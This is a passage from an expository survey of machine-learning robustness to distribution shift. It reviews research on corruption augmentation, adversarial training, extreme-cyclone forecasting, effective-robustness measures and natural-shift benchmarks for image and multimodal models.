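minimise the average of max L(w; x + δ, y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

For each picture, a search finds a small change that greatly increases the model's error, and the model then trains on the changed picture. Different changes become harmful as the model improves, so the developer has to repeat the search throughout training. A ten-step search makes training take roughly eleven times as long.

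### Similarity predicts the gain

Developers who want a fair score on a corruption benchmark leave its corruptions out of the training data. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) showed in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that this may not be enough. They trained models on small photographs with various simple edits and tested them on motion blur, which was not in the training data. Geometric edits, such as shifting the picture, greatly improved accuracy, while colour edits gave no improvement. Geometric edits probably helped because several slightly shifted copies of a picture, laid over one another, look much like motion blur.

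To measure this kind of similarity, they used the last hidden layer of a trained network, whose numbers summarise a picture just before the network picks a category. They assigned each edit t a position f(t), the average change it causes in those numbers over 100 pictures. Two edits are close together if they change the network's summary in similar ways, even if the programs that perform them have nothing in common. The minimal sample distance between a training scheme A and a corruption C is then

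d(A, C) = min ‖f(a) − average of f(c)‖,

where the minimum is over 100,000 edits a drawn from the scheme, and the average is over 100 versions c of the corruption. Only the closest edit counts. A scheme with 99 edits at a distance of 10 and one at a distance of 1 has a minimal sample distance of 1.

The main experiment used nine basic edits, five geometric and four affecting colour. The researchers trained a model with each of the 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations of these edits. They tested every model on 15 corruptions like those of ImageNet-C and, for each corruption, ranked the combinations by distance and by error. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, reaching 0.90 for impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels very bright or dark. It was much weaker for pixelation (0.35),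 file compression (0.33) and brightness (0.27).

This correlation may arise partly because a scheme with more edits is more likely to include one close to any given corruption. But that can't explain why geometric edits helped with motion blur and colour edits didn't.

If similarity explains the gains, the gains should shrink on corruptions unlike those in the benchmark. Mintun and colleagues designed 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least similar to ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 had about the same error rate as on ImageNet-C. The table shows error rates in percent. AutoAugment is a set of image edits that an automatic search selected to improve accuracy on clean images. Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of an image.

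| Training | ImageNet-C | New corruptions | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on new corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian performed equally well on ImageNet-C, but on the new corruptions AugMix kept about 60% of its gain and Patch Gaussian kept only an eighth. The gains also varied widely between corruptions. DeepAugment and AugMix together lowered the error by 31 points on one kind of striped noise but by only 2.3 points on a pattern of scattered sparkles. With two of the ten new corruptions excluded, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian had error rates of 57.3% and 57.2%, almost the same as the 57.4% for ordinary training.

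Hendrycks and colleagues had pointed out that none of the edits in AugMix and DeepAugment appear among ImageNet-C's corruptions. Mintun and colleagues' results show that some of the benefit still came from the edits' resemblance to those corruptions, but that at least the broadest methods also improved performance on dissimilar corruptions.

### A few similar examples are enough

Mintun and colleagues also trained models on a mixture of pictures with impulse noise and pictures with motion blur. As they reduced the share with impulse noise, the models' error on impulse noise stayed low until the share was almost zero. The researchers suggest that neural networks can learn well from examples they rarely see, which is encouraging for developers who can't predict exactly which conditions a model will meet.

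A second experiment used AugMix without its consistency loss. Training normally produces about 5 million different edits, but a fixed random set of about 1,000 worked equally well. A set of about 100 edits, chosen for similarity to the test corruptions, raised accuracy by about one point more. Choosing the least similar edits lowered it by about five points. Including an edit similar to each expected condition therefore mattered more than showing it often. The developer of the pedestrian camera would probably do better to add a few photographs each of fog, glare, rain and dirt than to fill the training set with fog.

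### Large pretrained and multimodal models

Training on a very large and varied collection of images may make a model less dependent on particular edits. Mintun and colleagues also tested a network first trained on about a billion Instagram pictures. Its error was 38.1% on ImageNet-C and 39.2% on the new corruptions, a much smaller difference than for the model trained with DeepAugment and AugMix. The Instagram model had lower error rates, but it was also a larger network, so the results don't fairly compare the training methods.

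Recent work on models that answer questions about pictures adds noise inside the model. Such a model turns each patch of a picture into a token, which in this case is a list of numbers z. Parikh, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models*, replaced about 10% of these tokens during training with

(1 − τ)z + τε,

where ε is Gaussian noise and τ is a random number up to 0.15. They blanked out another 2%. Besides answering questions, the model had to reconstruct the clean version of the altered patches from its middle layer.

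On clean pictures, three models trained with noise did better than copies trained the same way without it on 15, 18 and 17 of 18 benchmarks. Under severe noise, blur, simulated weather and digital corruption, the two models with detailed results did better than their copies on all 11 benchmarks tested. This is fairly good evidence that the benefit transfers to corrupted pictures, because training never altered the pictures themselves.

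The gains were small compared with the remaining damage. For Qwen2.5-VL, severe blur lowered accuracy on questions about text in pictures from 81.8% to 33.9%. With the new training, accuracy fell from 83.7% to 35.9%, still a drop of about 48 points. Besides noise, the method used blanked patches and reconstruction. When the researchers removed only the noise, scores on clean pictures fell by between 0.5% and 5%. They didn't repeat that comparison on corrupted pictures.

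Another approach is to give the model a second source for the same information. In *Self-Captioning Multimodal Interaction Tuning*, Ryan, Ip and colleagues (2026) added automatically written captions to training questions, so that the text repeated part of what the picture showed. For the smaller family of models, captioning half the examples cut errors caused by misleading or ambiguous pictures by 38.3%, but errors caused by text and picture together rose by 42.9%. Overall accuracy rose by 4.0%. In a separate experiment, captioning every example produced a model that did extremely badly on corrupted inputs.

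Side effects on other tasks were erratic. The largest model's score for reading text in pictures fell from 43.0 to 27.2 when a quarter of the examples had captions, but was 42.6 when half had them. This drop may be due to variation between training runs, since it disappeared when the share of examples with captions doubled. The two studies trained and tested models with at most about 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

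### Repeating or generating rare examples

Training can neglect a class that has few examples. A developer may have 10,000 scans of healthy patients and 100 of patients with a certain disease. Oversampling repeats the rare scans during training. Using each of them 100 times has nearly the same effect as multiplying its error by 100, and either change prevents the neglect. But the training data still covers only 100 patients with the disease, and the model may learn to recognise their scans instead of the disease.

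Oversampling also distorts the probabilities that the model reports. If r is the share of patients with the disease in use and s is their share in the training data after oversampling, the correction is

odds in use = model's odds × [r/(1 − r)] / [s/(1 − s)].

Suppose r is 1% and s is 50%. If the model gives a patient a 90% probability of having the disease, the odds are 9 to 1. The correction divides these odds by 99, which gives a probability of about 8%. A clinic that used the uncorrected 90% would greatly overestimate the risk. The formula assumes that oversampling changed only how common the disease is in the data, and that the model's probabilities were accurate for the oversampled data.

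A generator can produce new images of the rare class, but these may repeat the gaps in its training data. In the chest X-rays that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined, 80% of the images with a collapsed lung also showed a chest drain. A generator that copied this pattern would leave untreated patients as under-represented as before. To balance a set of 1,000 real images, 800 with drains and 200 without, the developer would have to generate 600 more without drains, and the generator would have learned what those look like from only 200 examples.

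Many image generators have trained on large outside collections, so they can add information that the developer's own data lack. The developer could often get the same information by searching those collections for real pictures. In a fair experiment, one copy of the model trains with added generated pictures and another with the same number of retrieved real ones. If the second copy received no extra pictures, the generator would be credited with a benefit that any extra pictures might have brought. Comparing against other added images changed the conclusion in Sarkar's experiment with simple shapes, where random balanced images helped more than targeted ones.

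For medical images, the test should also include images from a hospital that supplied none to the classifier or the generator. Both could learn features of a hospital's scanner that have nothing to do with the disease, and a test on images from the same hospital might not reveal this. The test at the new hospital is often small, because the disease is rare there too. A detection rate of 80% measured on 40 patients has a standard error of about 6 points, so an apparent gain of 5 points from generated images could easily be chance.

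### Removing the strongest cyclones

Developers can't oversample an event that has never happened. Weather researchers use the term "gray swan" for an extreme event that is physically possible but absent from the records. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created artificial gray swans by removing strong storms from the training data.

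They used FourCastNet, an AI model that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead and repeats this step to forecast several days. It learns from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather, here for 1979 to 2015. The researchers measured a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre in hectopascals (hPa), where a lower pressure means a stronger storm. They prepared five training sets:

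- one with all the data;
- one without any moment when the pressure somewhere in the tropics was below 988 hPa, which removed roughly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5 and a quarter of the data;
- one of the same reduced size that kept all the strong cyclones and left out other moments at random;
- one without strong cyclones in the western Pacific only;
- one without strong cyclones in the North Atlantic only.

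They trained five copies on each set, 25 models in all. They tested each model by having it forecast 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, the study's threshold for Category 5. Each model made 51 forecasts per storm from slightly different starting conditions.

For Hurricane Lee in 2023, for example, nearly all the forecasts from models trained on complete or randomly reduced data reached a pressure below 970 hPa. The models trained without strong cyclones predicted that Lee would weaken at first, and their forecasts stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. Across the 20 storms, none of their forecasts reached the lowest pressure that occurred. When a forecast began with a storm stronger than any tropical one in the training data, these models predicted that the storm would weaken.

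The random reduction rules out the smaller amount of data as the cause. The failure would also have been easy to miss, because the models trained without strong cyclones were about as good as the others at forecasting global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the strongest ones.

Their training data did include storms outside the tropics with equally low pressures. These were little help in forecasting tropical cyclones, because they get their energy differently and their pressure and wind are less closely related. Strong tropical cyclones from another ocean did help. Models trained without strong cyclones in the western Pacific still predicted that storms there would intensify, and for 3 of the 13 storms tested they did about as well as models trained on the complete data. In a later article, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues report that other AI weather models can similarly forecast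 extreme rainfall that is unprecedented in a region if it is common elsewhere.

All 25 models were trained with Gaussian noise added to their inputs because their forecasts became unstable without it. The noise stabilized the forecasts but didn't make up for the storms missing from the training data. This fits the findings on images, since a strong cyclone is a coordinated change in wind, pressure and other variables that random noise almost never resembles.

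The experiment tested one model design, from 2022, on a large extrapolation. The weakest test storms were 18 hPa deeper than the cut-off, so the result doesn't show how a model would do on a storm slightly beyond the record. Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to have the same limitation because they learn in much the same way, but they haven't repeated the experiment on them.

### Newer forecasts and generated storms

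Later studies of extremes have had mixed results. *Beyond the record* (2026) describes a global assessment in which AI models underestimated how often weather records fell and by how much. It also explains why such comparisons can mislead. If tomorrow's temperature has an average of 30 degrees and a standard deviation of 3, a perfect forecaster might predict the average. On the rare days that turn out hotter than 36 degrees, the temperature averages about 37, so the perfect forecast looks 7 degrees too low. The cyclone experiment is less open to this objection because every version of the model was tested on the same storms.

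Many newer models predict a range of outcomes instead of one. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) found that such models forecast record heat better than physics-based models. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared AI forecasts of cyclones with the European weather centre's physics-based forecasts. FGN, an AI model, predicted the storm's position better for about 90% of the 41 storms compared in 2025. But FGN and another AI model underestimated the highest winds, and the physics-based forecasts were closer.

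Both AI models were trained first on ERA5, where the strongest cyclone winds are too weak, and then on newer data with stronger winds. They still predicted weaker winds than those in the newer data. Adding better examples late in training may only partly correct an earlier error, although the study didn't isolate the effect of the second stage. None of these models had strong cyclones removed from its training data, so their success doesn't contradict Sun and colleagues' result.

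One way to fill gaps in rainfall records is to generate the missing storms. In 2025, Sun and colleagues wrote that generative AI had not yet been shown to produce physically realistic extremes beyond its training data. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) tested whether it could, using a rainfall generator, StormGen, trained without the most severe storms. The researchers set the exclusion rule in advance, then generated 32 versions of each excluded storm from its initial rainfall and an instruction to produce an extreme storm, without giving its length or intensity. The generated storms filled the excluded range and extended towards the longest and most intense real storms.

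This is an easier task than FourCastNet's, because StormGen was instructed to make the storm extreme, while FourCastNet had to predict from the state of the atmosphere that a storm would become extreme. Filling the range also doesn't show how often such storms occur.

Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, start from real storms and use gradients from a weather model to find small changes in the starting conditions that lead to a chosen extreme outcome. They turned Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, into a storm that followed a path like that of Hurricane Sandy in 2012 but had a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower. They suggest using such storms as training data, among other uses. The storms can only be as realistic as the weather model that produces them, and testing whether training on them improves forecasts requires a separate experiment.

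Sun and colleagues consider storms from physics-based models more promising than those from generative AI because the physics-based storms obey physical laws. However, it is hard to place such a storm in a realistic global weather pattern without causing impossible forecasts elsewhere.

### What the repairs cost

Retraining can make a model worse on ordinary inputs. In a comparison by Hendrycks and colleagues on clean pictures from 200 ImageNet categories, a ResNet-50 with ordinary training had an error rate of 7.9%, and one with adversarial training had 25.1%. The adversarially trained model came from other researchers, who used a fast training method, so adversarial examples may not account for the whole difference. The error rate was slightly higher than the ordinary model's with speckle noise, at 8.1%, and lower with DeepAugment (7.5%) and AugMix (7.1%).

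Training that reduces errors on one corruption can also increase them on another. In Mintun and colleagues' tests on small photographs, Patch Gaussian lowered the error on a kind of scattered noise from 42.9% to 9.0% but raised the error on colour fringing, which cheap lenses produce, from 42.9% to 59.5%. Both changes were much larger than the variation over ten training runs. A developer who retrained a camera to cope with sensor noise and tested it only on noise would miss the increase in errors on colour fringing.

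Sarkar found a related problem when correcting a model that outlines objects in artificial scenes. The model relied too much on the background, so Sarkar added a penalty for responding differently to the same objects in different settings. The overlap between its outlines and the true ones rose from 0.948 to 0.998, where 1 is perfect. But the ratio F, which measures how much the error depends on a factor, rose from 2.2 to 134.5 for camera angle and from 10.3 to 97.6 for light intensity. Because the model had few errors left, even a very high F may reflect small differences. The penalty did not help here, since training on the same kind of corrective images without it gave an overlap of 0.9995.

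### From a training experiment to use

Researchers have to train several copies of each model to separate the effect of the added examples from random variation. They also have to keep some types of failure out of the training data entirely to find out whether an improvement extends to new failures. Mintun and colleagues recommend dividing corruptions into dissimilar training, validation and test groups, as developers already divide pictures. By this standard, ImageNet-C is a small test, because its millions of images cover only 15 types of corruption.

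Whether a repair reduces failures in use depends on how common each condition is. The pedestrian camera in the earlier example misses 40% of pedestrians in foggy dusk, which makes up 0.1% of encounters, and 2% in clear daylight, which makes up 89%. Suppose retraining lowers the miss rate in foggy dusk to 10% but raises the rate in clear daylight to 2.2%, and changes nothing else. In every 10,000 encounters, the camera then misses 3 fewer pedestrians in foggy dusk and about 18 more in clear daylight.

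The retraining would cause more misses than it prevented if it raised the miss rate in clear daylight by more than about 0.03 percentage points. Detecting a rise that small would take roughly 1.4 million clear-daylight photographs for each version of the camera, or fewer if the tester ran both versions on the same photographs. In a port where foggy dusk made up 1% of encounters and clear daylight 88%, the same retraining would prevent 30 misses and cause about 18.

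## Comparisons with naturally occurring shifts

The pedestrian camera retrained on simulated fog may do well in new simulated fog and still fail in the port. To find out how often this happens, researchers test many models on both altered and unaltered pictures and check whether those that withstand the synthetic shift also withstand the natural one. More accurate models tend to score higher on every test, so researchers have to separate robustness from ordinary accuracy.

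### Accuracy beyond what the ordinary score predicts

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) uses two example models to illustrate the problem. One classifies 80% of ordinary test pictures correctly and 75% of pictures in a shifted set. The other scores 90% and 76%. The second model is slightly more accurate on the shifted pictures, but the paper calls the first more robust because its accuracy drops by only 5 percentage points, compared with 14 for the second.

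Their main measure compares a model's accuracy under a shift with the accuracy its ordinary score would predict. For a model f, let acc₁(f) be its accuracy on the ordinary test set and acc₂(f) its accuracy on the shifted one. Let β(x) be the shifted accuracy typical of standard models whose ordinary accuracy is x. The effective robustness of f is

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

To find β, the researchers convert each accuracy a into its logit, ln(a/(1 − a)), and fit a straight line through the standard models:

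logit β(x) = w × logit(x) + b.

On this scale, a rise from 90% to 93% counts about as much as one from 50% to 60%. Suppose the line predicts 68% for a model with 80% ordinary accuracy and 80% for one with 90%. The first model in the example then has an effective robustness of 7 points, and the second has −4 points.

A model can also gain effective robustness by getting worse at ordinary pictures. Taori and colleagues therefore use a second measure, relative robustness, which is the change in shifted accuracy when a developer turns a model f into a new version f′:

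τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f).

If the developer had made the 80% model by retraining the 90% one, effective robustness would have risen by 11 points, but relative robustness would be −1 point. The retrained model would be worse on both test sets. A useful repair needs positive values on both measures.

### 204 models on unaltered photographs

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 conditions. The synthetic shifts included noise, blur, simulated weather and adversarial examples. The natural shifts included ImageNetV2, which other researchers collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure, and ObjectNet, which shows objects from varied angles against varied backgrounds. People had checked the labels, and participants in a separate experiment recognised the ImageNetV2 pictures about as well as the original ones, so an ideal model would lose little accuracy on them.

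Models' ordinary ImageNet accuracy predicted their accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly and their accuracy on ObjectNet very well. Most models trained to be robust followed the same trend line as standard ones. A model's effective robustness is how far its accuracy lies above that line. Among the models not used to fit the line, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial examples. A ResNet-50 trained on simulated fog scored 0.8 percentage points below the line on ImageNetV2.

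The main exception was training on larger and more varied collections of pictures, but the gains were small and inconsistent. Among the more accurate models, a network trained on 11,000 categories was 2.1 points above the line, and several trained on a billion Instagram pictures were about 1.5 points above it. A network trained on 300 million pictures from a Google collection was 0.2 points below it. At best, extra data reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5. The researchers also trained models on subsets of ImageNet, ranging from half to a thirty-second of the full set. Models trained on more pictures were more accurate, but their effective robustness was no higher. This suggests that the variety of the data may matter more than the amount.

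### Exceptions in video frames

Corruption tests were a better guide to performance on still frames from videos. Robustness to corruptions had a correlation of 0.61 with effective robustness (accuracy beyond that predicted from the standard test set) on one collection of frames and 0.52 on another, taken from YouTube. Training a ResNet-50 on compressed pictures raised its accuracy on the YouTube frames by 6.3 points and gave it an effective robustness of 5.4 points. Training on pictures with Gaussian noise raised accuracy by 4.0 points and gave an effective robustness of 3.6. Online video is heavily compressed, which may explain why training on compressed pictures helped, but Taori and colleagues left the cause for later work. The same training did not help consistently on other natural shifts.

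A stricter test counts an answer as correct only if the model is right about a frame and all of its similar neighbours (up to 20). Adversarially trained models were on average 6.7 points above the line on one collection and 4.9 on the other. This is plausible because neighbouring frames differ by small changes, as an adversarial example does from its original. But adversarial training had greatly reduced these models' ordinary accuracy, and the ResNet-50 versions scored on average 8.5 points lower than an ordinary ResNet-50 on the first collection and 0.7 points lower on the second. A developer who wanted consistent answers from frame to frame would usually have done better without adversarial training.

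No single corruption predicted robustness to every natural shift. Robustness to simulated fog correlated with effective robustness at 0.28 on ImageNetV2 and −0.64 on the stricter test with the first video collection. The second correlation is probably negative because adversarially trained models do badly on low-contrast images but well when frames change slightly.

Even a high correlation would not show that training on a corruption improves performance on real pictures. One model trained on pictures with altered colour saturation lost only 1 point of accuracy when saturation changed, while an ordinary model lost 12. On the stricter video test, they lost 18 and 19 points respectively.

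### Drawings, blur and French shopfronts

Hendrycks and colleagues replied to an early version of this work with several new sets of unaltered pictures. ImageNet-R contains 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet categories. Real Blurry Images contains 1,000 photographs that the researchers found by searching the photo site Flickr for an object's name and the word "blurry". For StreetView StoreFronts, they trained models to recognise 20 types of business from pictures taken in the United States, Canada and Mexico in 2019. Each shifted test set differed from those pictures only in the year, the camera or the country.

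The table shows error rates in percent for ResNet-50 models trained in different ways. AugMix and DeepAugment are the image-altering methods described in the section on training.

| Training | Renditions | Simulated blur | Real blur | Shopfronts, North America | Shopfronts, France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.9 | 65 | 58.7 | 27.2 | 56.7 |
| Speckle noise | 62.1 | 62 | 56.9 | 28.5 | 57.4 |
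| AugMix | 58.9 | 54 | 54.4 | 26.6 | 55.4 |
| DeepAugment | 57.8 | 55 | 54.2 | 30.5 | 59.1 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.2 | 45 | 51.7 | – | – |

DeepAugment and AugMix together cut the error on renditions by 10.7 points, although neither method uses drawings or paintings. With small exceptions, models that did better on simulated blur also did better on real blur. But the best method cut error by 20 points on simulated blur and only 7 on real blur, so a developer relying on the simulated test would have expected nearly three times the actual gain. With 1,000 photographs, each error rate for real blur has a standard error of about 1.6 points, which is small enough to distinguish the best method from ordinary training, but not AugMix from DeepAugment.

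The error roughly doubled on pictures from France, regardless of the training method. AugMix lowered the error in France by 1.3 points, but it also lowered the error in North America by 0.6 points. Changing the year or the camera made little difference. The ordinary model had an error of 27.7% on pictures from 2017 and 28.6% on pictures from an older camera. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that French shops have noticeably different architecture and storefront designs, which edits to texture and colour do not reproduce.

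They found a similar limit in photographs of clothing. A model trained on moderately hidden garments scored 77.6 out of 100 on similar photographs and 41.2 when the garments were heavily hidden. The best of the other methods raised the second score only to 43.2, even though one method blanked out rectangles in the training pictures to imitate hidden objects. This suggests that, for the pedestrian camera, augmentation may help less with the child half hidden by a van than with the blur from a dirty lens.

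### Where the two studies conflict

Taori and colleagues concluded that there is often little or no transfer from synthetic to natural shifts. Hendrycks and colleagues called their results clear evidence against the hypothesis that such training can't help with natural shifts. The measurements conflict much less than these conclusions. When Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment models to their comparison, the ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix was 10.2 points above the line on renditions, but DeepAugment gave no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

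The kind of shift explains most of this difference. Renditions and blur change a picture's local texture, and DeepAugment and AugMix train a model to depend less on it. ImageNetV2 consists of ordinary photographs, ObjectNet changes the viewpoint and background, and the French shopfronts change what is in the picture. On ImageNet-R, the correlation between robustness to corruptions and effective robustness was 0.35 for all the non-standard models and 0.76 for models trained to be robust by methods other than adversarial training.

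The choice between raw accuracy and accuracy beyond the trend matters less for these augmentation methods. On clean pictures from the 200 categories in ImageNet-R, the ordinary ResNet-50 has an error of 7.9% and the one with both methods 8.0%, so clean accuracy can't explain the gain on renditions. The choice matters more for larger networks. ResNet-152 lowers the error on renditions from 63.9% to 58.7%, but it also lowers the clean error to 6.8%. Hendrycks and colleagues count this as evidence that larger models are more robust, whereas Taori and colleagues would count only the part that the better clean accuracy doesn't predict. Raw accuracy at the port is what matters to a user choosing a model for use there, but a researcher testing whether a training method improves accuracy in fog in particular needs the accuracy beyond the trend.

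Users also do not always want a model to get better at recognising renditions. If the pedestrian camera learns to recognise painted people, the vehicle may brake for a person pictured in an advertisement on the side of a bus.

### Choosing corruptions that predict natural shifts

Testers could choose a better set of corruptions if some resemble natural shifts more than others. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, started with 40 corruptions and measured how well training on one protects a model against another. If training on noise protects against blur half as well as training on blur does, and training on blur protects against noise a quarter as well as training on noise does, the overlap between noise and blur is the average of these two fractions, 0.375.

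They used these overlaps to sort the corruptions into six groups, including blurs, lighting changes, colour distortions and spatial changes such as rotation. They then drew thousands of random selections of corruptions and compared how much accuracy 21 models lost on each selection with how much they lost on five natural test sets. The average correlation was 0.67 when all six corruptions came from two groups, 0.72 with one from each of the six groups, and 0.75 with three from each. Selections dominated by one or two groups had lower correlations. ImageNet-C, which contains many noise and blur corruptions, averaged 0.70.

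The improvement over ImageNet-C is modest and limited to some natural shifts. The correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.71 for renditions but fell from 0.86 to 0.79 for ImageNetV2. With 21 models, a correlation of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.11, although part of that error cancels when the same models appear in both comparisons.

The correlation of 0.86 for ImageNetV2 is also much higher than the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found, but the two studies used different models and measures. Laugros and colleagues compared plain losses of accuracy, and their models ranged from a ResNet-18, which gets about 70% of ordinary ImageNet pictures right, to much larger networks trained on web images. More accurate models tend to lose less on both kinds of test, which probably explains much of the higher correlation. The advice to cover several kinds of change evenly doesn't depend on this figure,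 since all the selections benefited equally from this effect.

### A test with 31,000 networks

Most developers take a network trained on a large general collection and retrain it briefly on their own pictures. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) reports more than 31,000 such retrainings, using nine network designs. The study used 172 pairs of data sets, with one set in each pair for training and the other for the shifted test, on subjects including drawings, wildlife photographs, satellite images and tissue slides. ResNet-50's average error across the tasks rose from 12.4% on ordinary test pictures to 40.6% on the shifted ones.

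The researchers measured how well each test predicted error under a natural shift. Error on corrupted pictures correlated strongly with error under the natural shift, but so did error on ordinary pictures. They then fitted a line that predicts shifted accuracy from ordinary accuracy, and checked which tests could predict the remaining differences. Corrupted pictures added little information. The best predictor was accuracy on another natural shift. A developer preparing a camera for one port would therefore learn more by testing it in a second port than by adding noise to pictures of the inland city.

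Corruptions were more useful for checking calibration, which is whether a model that reports 90% confidence is right about 90% of the time. Models that were well calibrated on ordinary pictures were often badly calibrated under a natural shift, and tests on corrupted pictures predicted this better than tests on ordinary ones.

The straight line that Taori and colleagues found on ImageNetV2 appeared for only some of the 172 pairs. For other pairs, models with almost identical ordinary accuracy differed widely on the shifted pictures, nearly all the models failed, or there was no clear pattern. Effective robustness has little meaning in these cases because there is no reliable trend to compare a model with. But higher ordinary accuracy was never systematically associated with lower accuracy on the shifted pictures.

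Retraining on pictures altered with AugMix or a similar method tended to improve accuracy on the natural shifts, especially when training pictures were scarce. Altered pictures can therefore help in training even where they add little to a test.

### Real fog, snow and darkness

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tested models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on. The models had learned from Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs. The researchers applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at medium severity to other Cityscapes pictures, and compared the models' scores on these with their scores on photographs of similar streets in real fog, rain, snow and darkness.

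| Simulated condition | Real condition | Correlation of the models' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All four | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that the average is a reliable proxy when comparing models. They did not adjust for ordinary accuracy, so some of the 0.76 correlation probably reflects better models doing better everywhere, but that can't explain why the correlation for fog is so low. Squaring the correlations shows that simulated scores account for about 75% of the variation in real scores for snow and 12% for fog. A score in this kind of simulated fog would therefore be a poor basis for choosing a pedestrian camera.

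Simulated frost, made by overlaying a picture of frost on the photograph, was a better guide to performance in real fog than simulated fog was. The result for night is less surprising, because the corruption brightens the picture. In both cases, the corruption's name was a poor guide to which real condition it could stand for. A high correlation also does not establish what error rate to expect in real conditions. If every model missed twice as many pedestrians in real snow as in simulated snow, the correlation would be perfect, but the simulated error rate would be half the real one.

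### Models trained on web-scale data

Models such as CLIP, which learn from hundreds of millions of web pictures and their captions, can score far above the trend line for ImageNet classifiers, especially on drawings. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that much of this advantage depends on which test set is treated as the ordinary one.

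ImageNet's test set matches the training data of an ImageNet classifier but not of CLIP. CLIP therefore scores lower on it, the line predicts a low score under a shift, and CLIP's actual score looks surprisingly good. When the researchers used pictures from a web collection as the ordinary test instead, the ImageNet classifiers mostly appeared more robust. They proposed using both ordinary accuracies, x and y, in the prediction:

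logit β(x, y) = w₁ × logit(x) + w₂ × logit(y) + b.

When accuracy on drawings was predicted from ImageNet accuracy alone, models trained on 15 million pictures from the web collection LAION scored an average of 6.0 points above the prediction. Adding a test on ordinary web pictures reduced the average difference to 0.0 points, because the models' accuracy on those pictures helped predict their accuracy on drawings. The method requires knowing what a model was trained on, so it cannot be used on many commercial models.

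*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested whether CLIP does well on drawings because it trained on drawings. The researchers labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand, trained classifiers to tell photographs from renditions such as drawings, and used the classifiers to select 57 million pictures that were almost all photographs. They then trained one CLIP model on these and another on a random LAION sample of the same size. After they removed wrongly sorted pictures from the test sets, the photograph-trained model recognised 17.8% of renditions and the other model 39.6%. On photographs, the photograph-trained model did slightly better, at 39.7% against 37.0%.

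Replacing 13 million of the photographs with renditions raised accuracy on renditions to 40.8%. The random sample had done almost as well, with clear renditions making up an estimated 8% to 14% of its pictures and many others ambiguous. The proportional loss from removing renditions was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million pictures, so more photographs did not make up for the missing renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect other shifts to behave the same way but tested only this one. If they are right, a web-trained pedestrian detector that works in fog probably learned to do so from pictures of fog.

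Efforts to make these models robust can still fail on natural pictures. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) used ImageNet-A, a set of difficult unaltered photographs, to test a version of CLIP designed for robustness. That version got 34.2% right, less than ordinary CLIP. SigLIP2, a newer model, did best in nearly all conditions. The audit suggests that more varied training data may be the reason, but it compared finished models and didn't isolate the cause.

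### Wildlife, satellite and medical images

Camera traps photograph passing animals automatically, and biologists often install recognition software at new sites without retraining it, according to *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026). *WildIng* (2026) reports that wildlife models built on CLIP often perform poorly at new locations when they use only visual information.

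*Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) describes two standard tests for naturally occurring shifts. In iWildCam, the test images come from cameras at sites not used for training. In FMoW, a model learns to recognise land uses, such as airports and bridges, from over 340,000 satellite images of 45 countries. It is then tested on about 72,000 later images of 17 other countries.

*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) found that CLIP does poorly on both tests without retraining. Retraining on the task's own pictures helped substantially. One common method, which averages the weights of the original and retrained models, did well on familiar sites and countries but gained less on new ones. Training on web-scale data has therefore not removed the problem of new places. These studies didn't compare the natural shifts with synthetic ones, so they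 don't show whether a corruption test would have predicted the failures.

The 2026 comparison of medical scanners described earlier did include that check, and images generated to imitate the new scanner were a better guide than the usual perturbations. Simulating the change a hospital expects may therefore be more useful than applying a general set of corruptions, if the hospital has enough images from the new scanner to build the simulation.

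### Shifts that researchers choose

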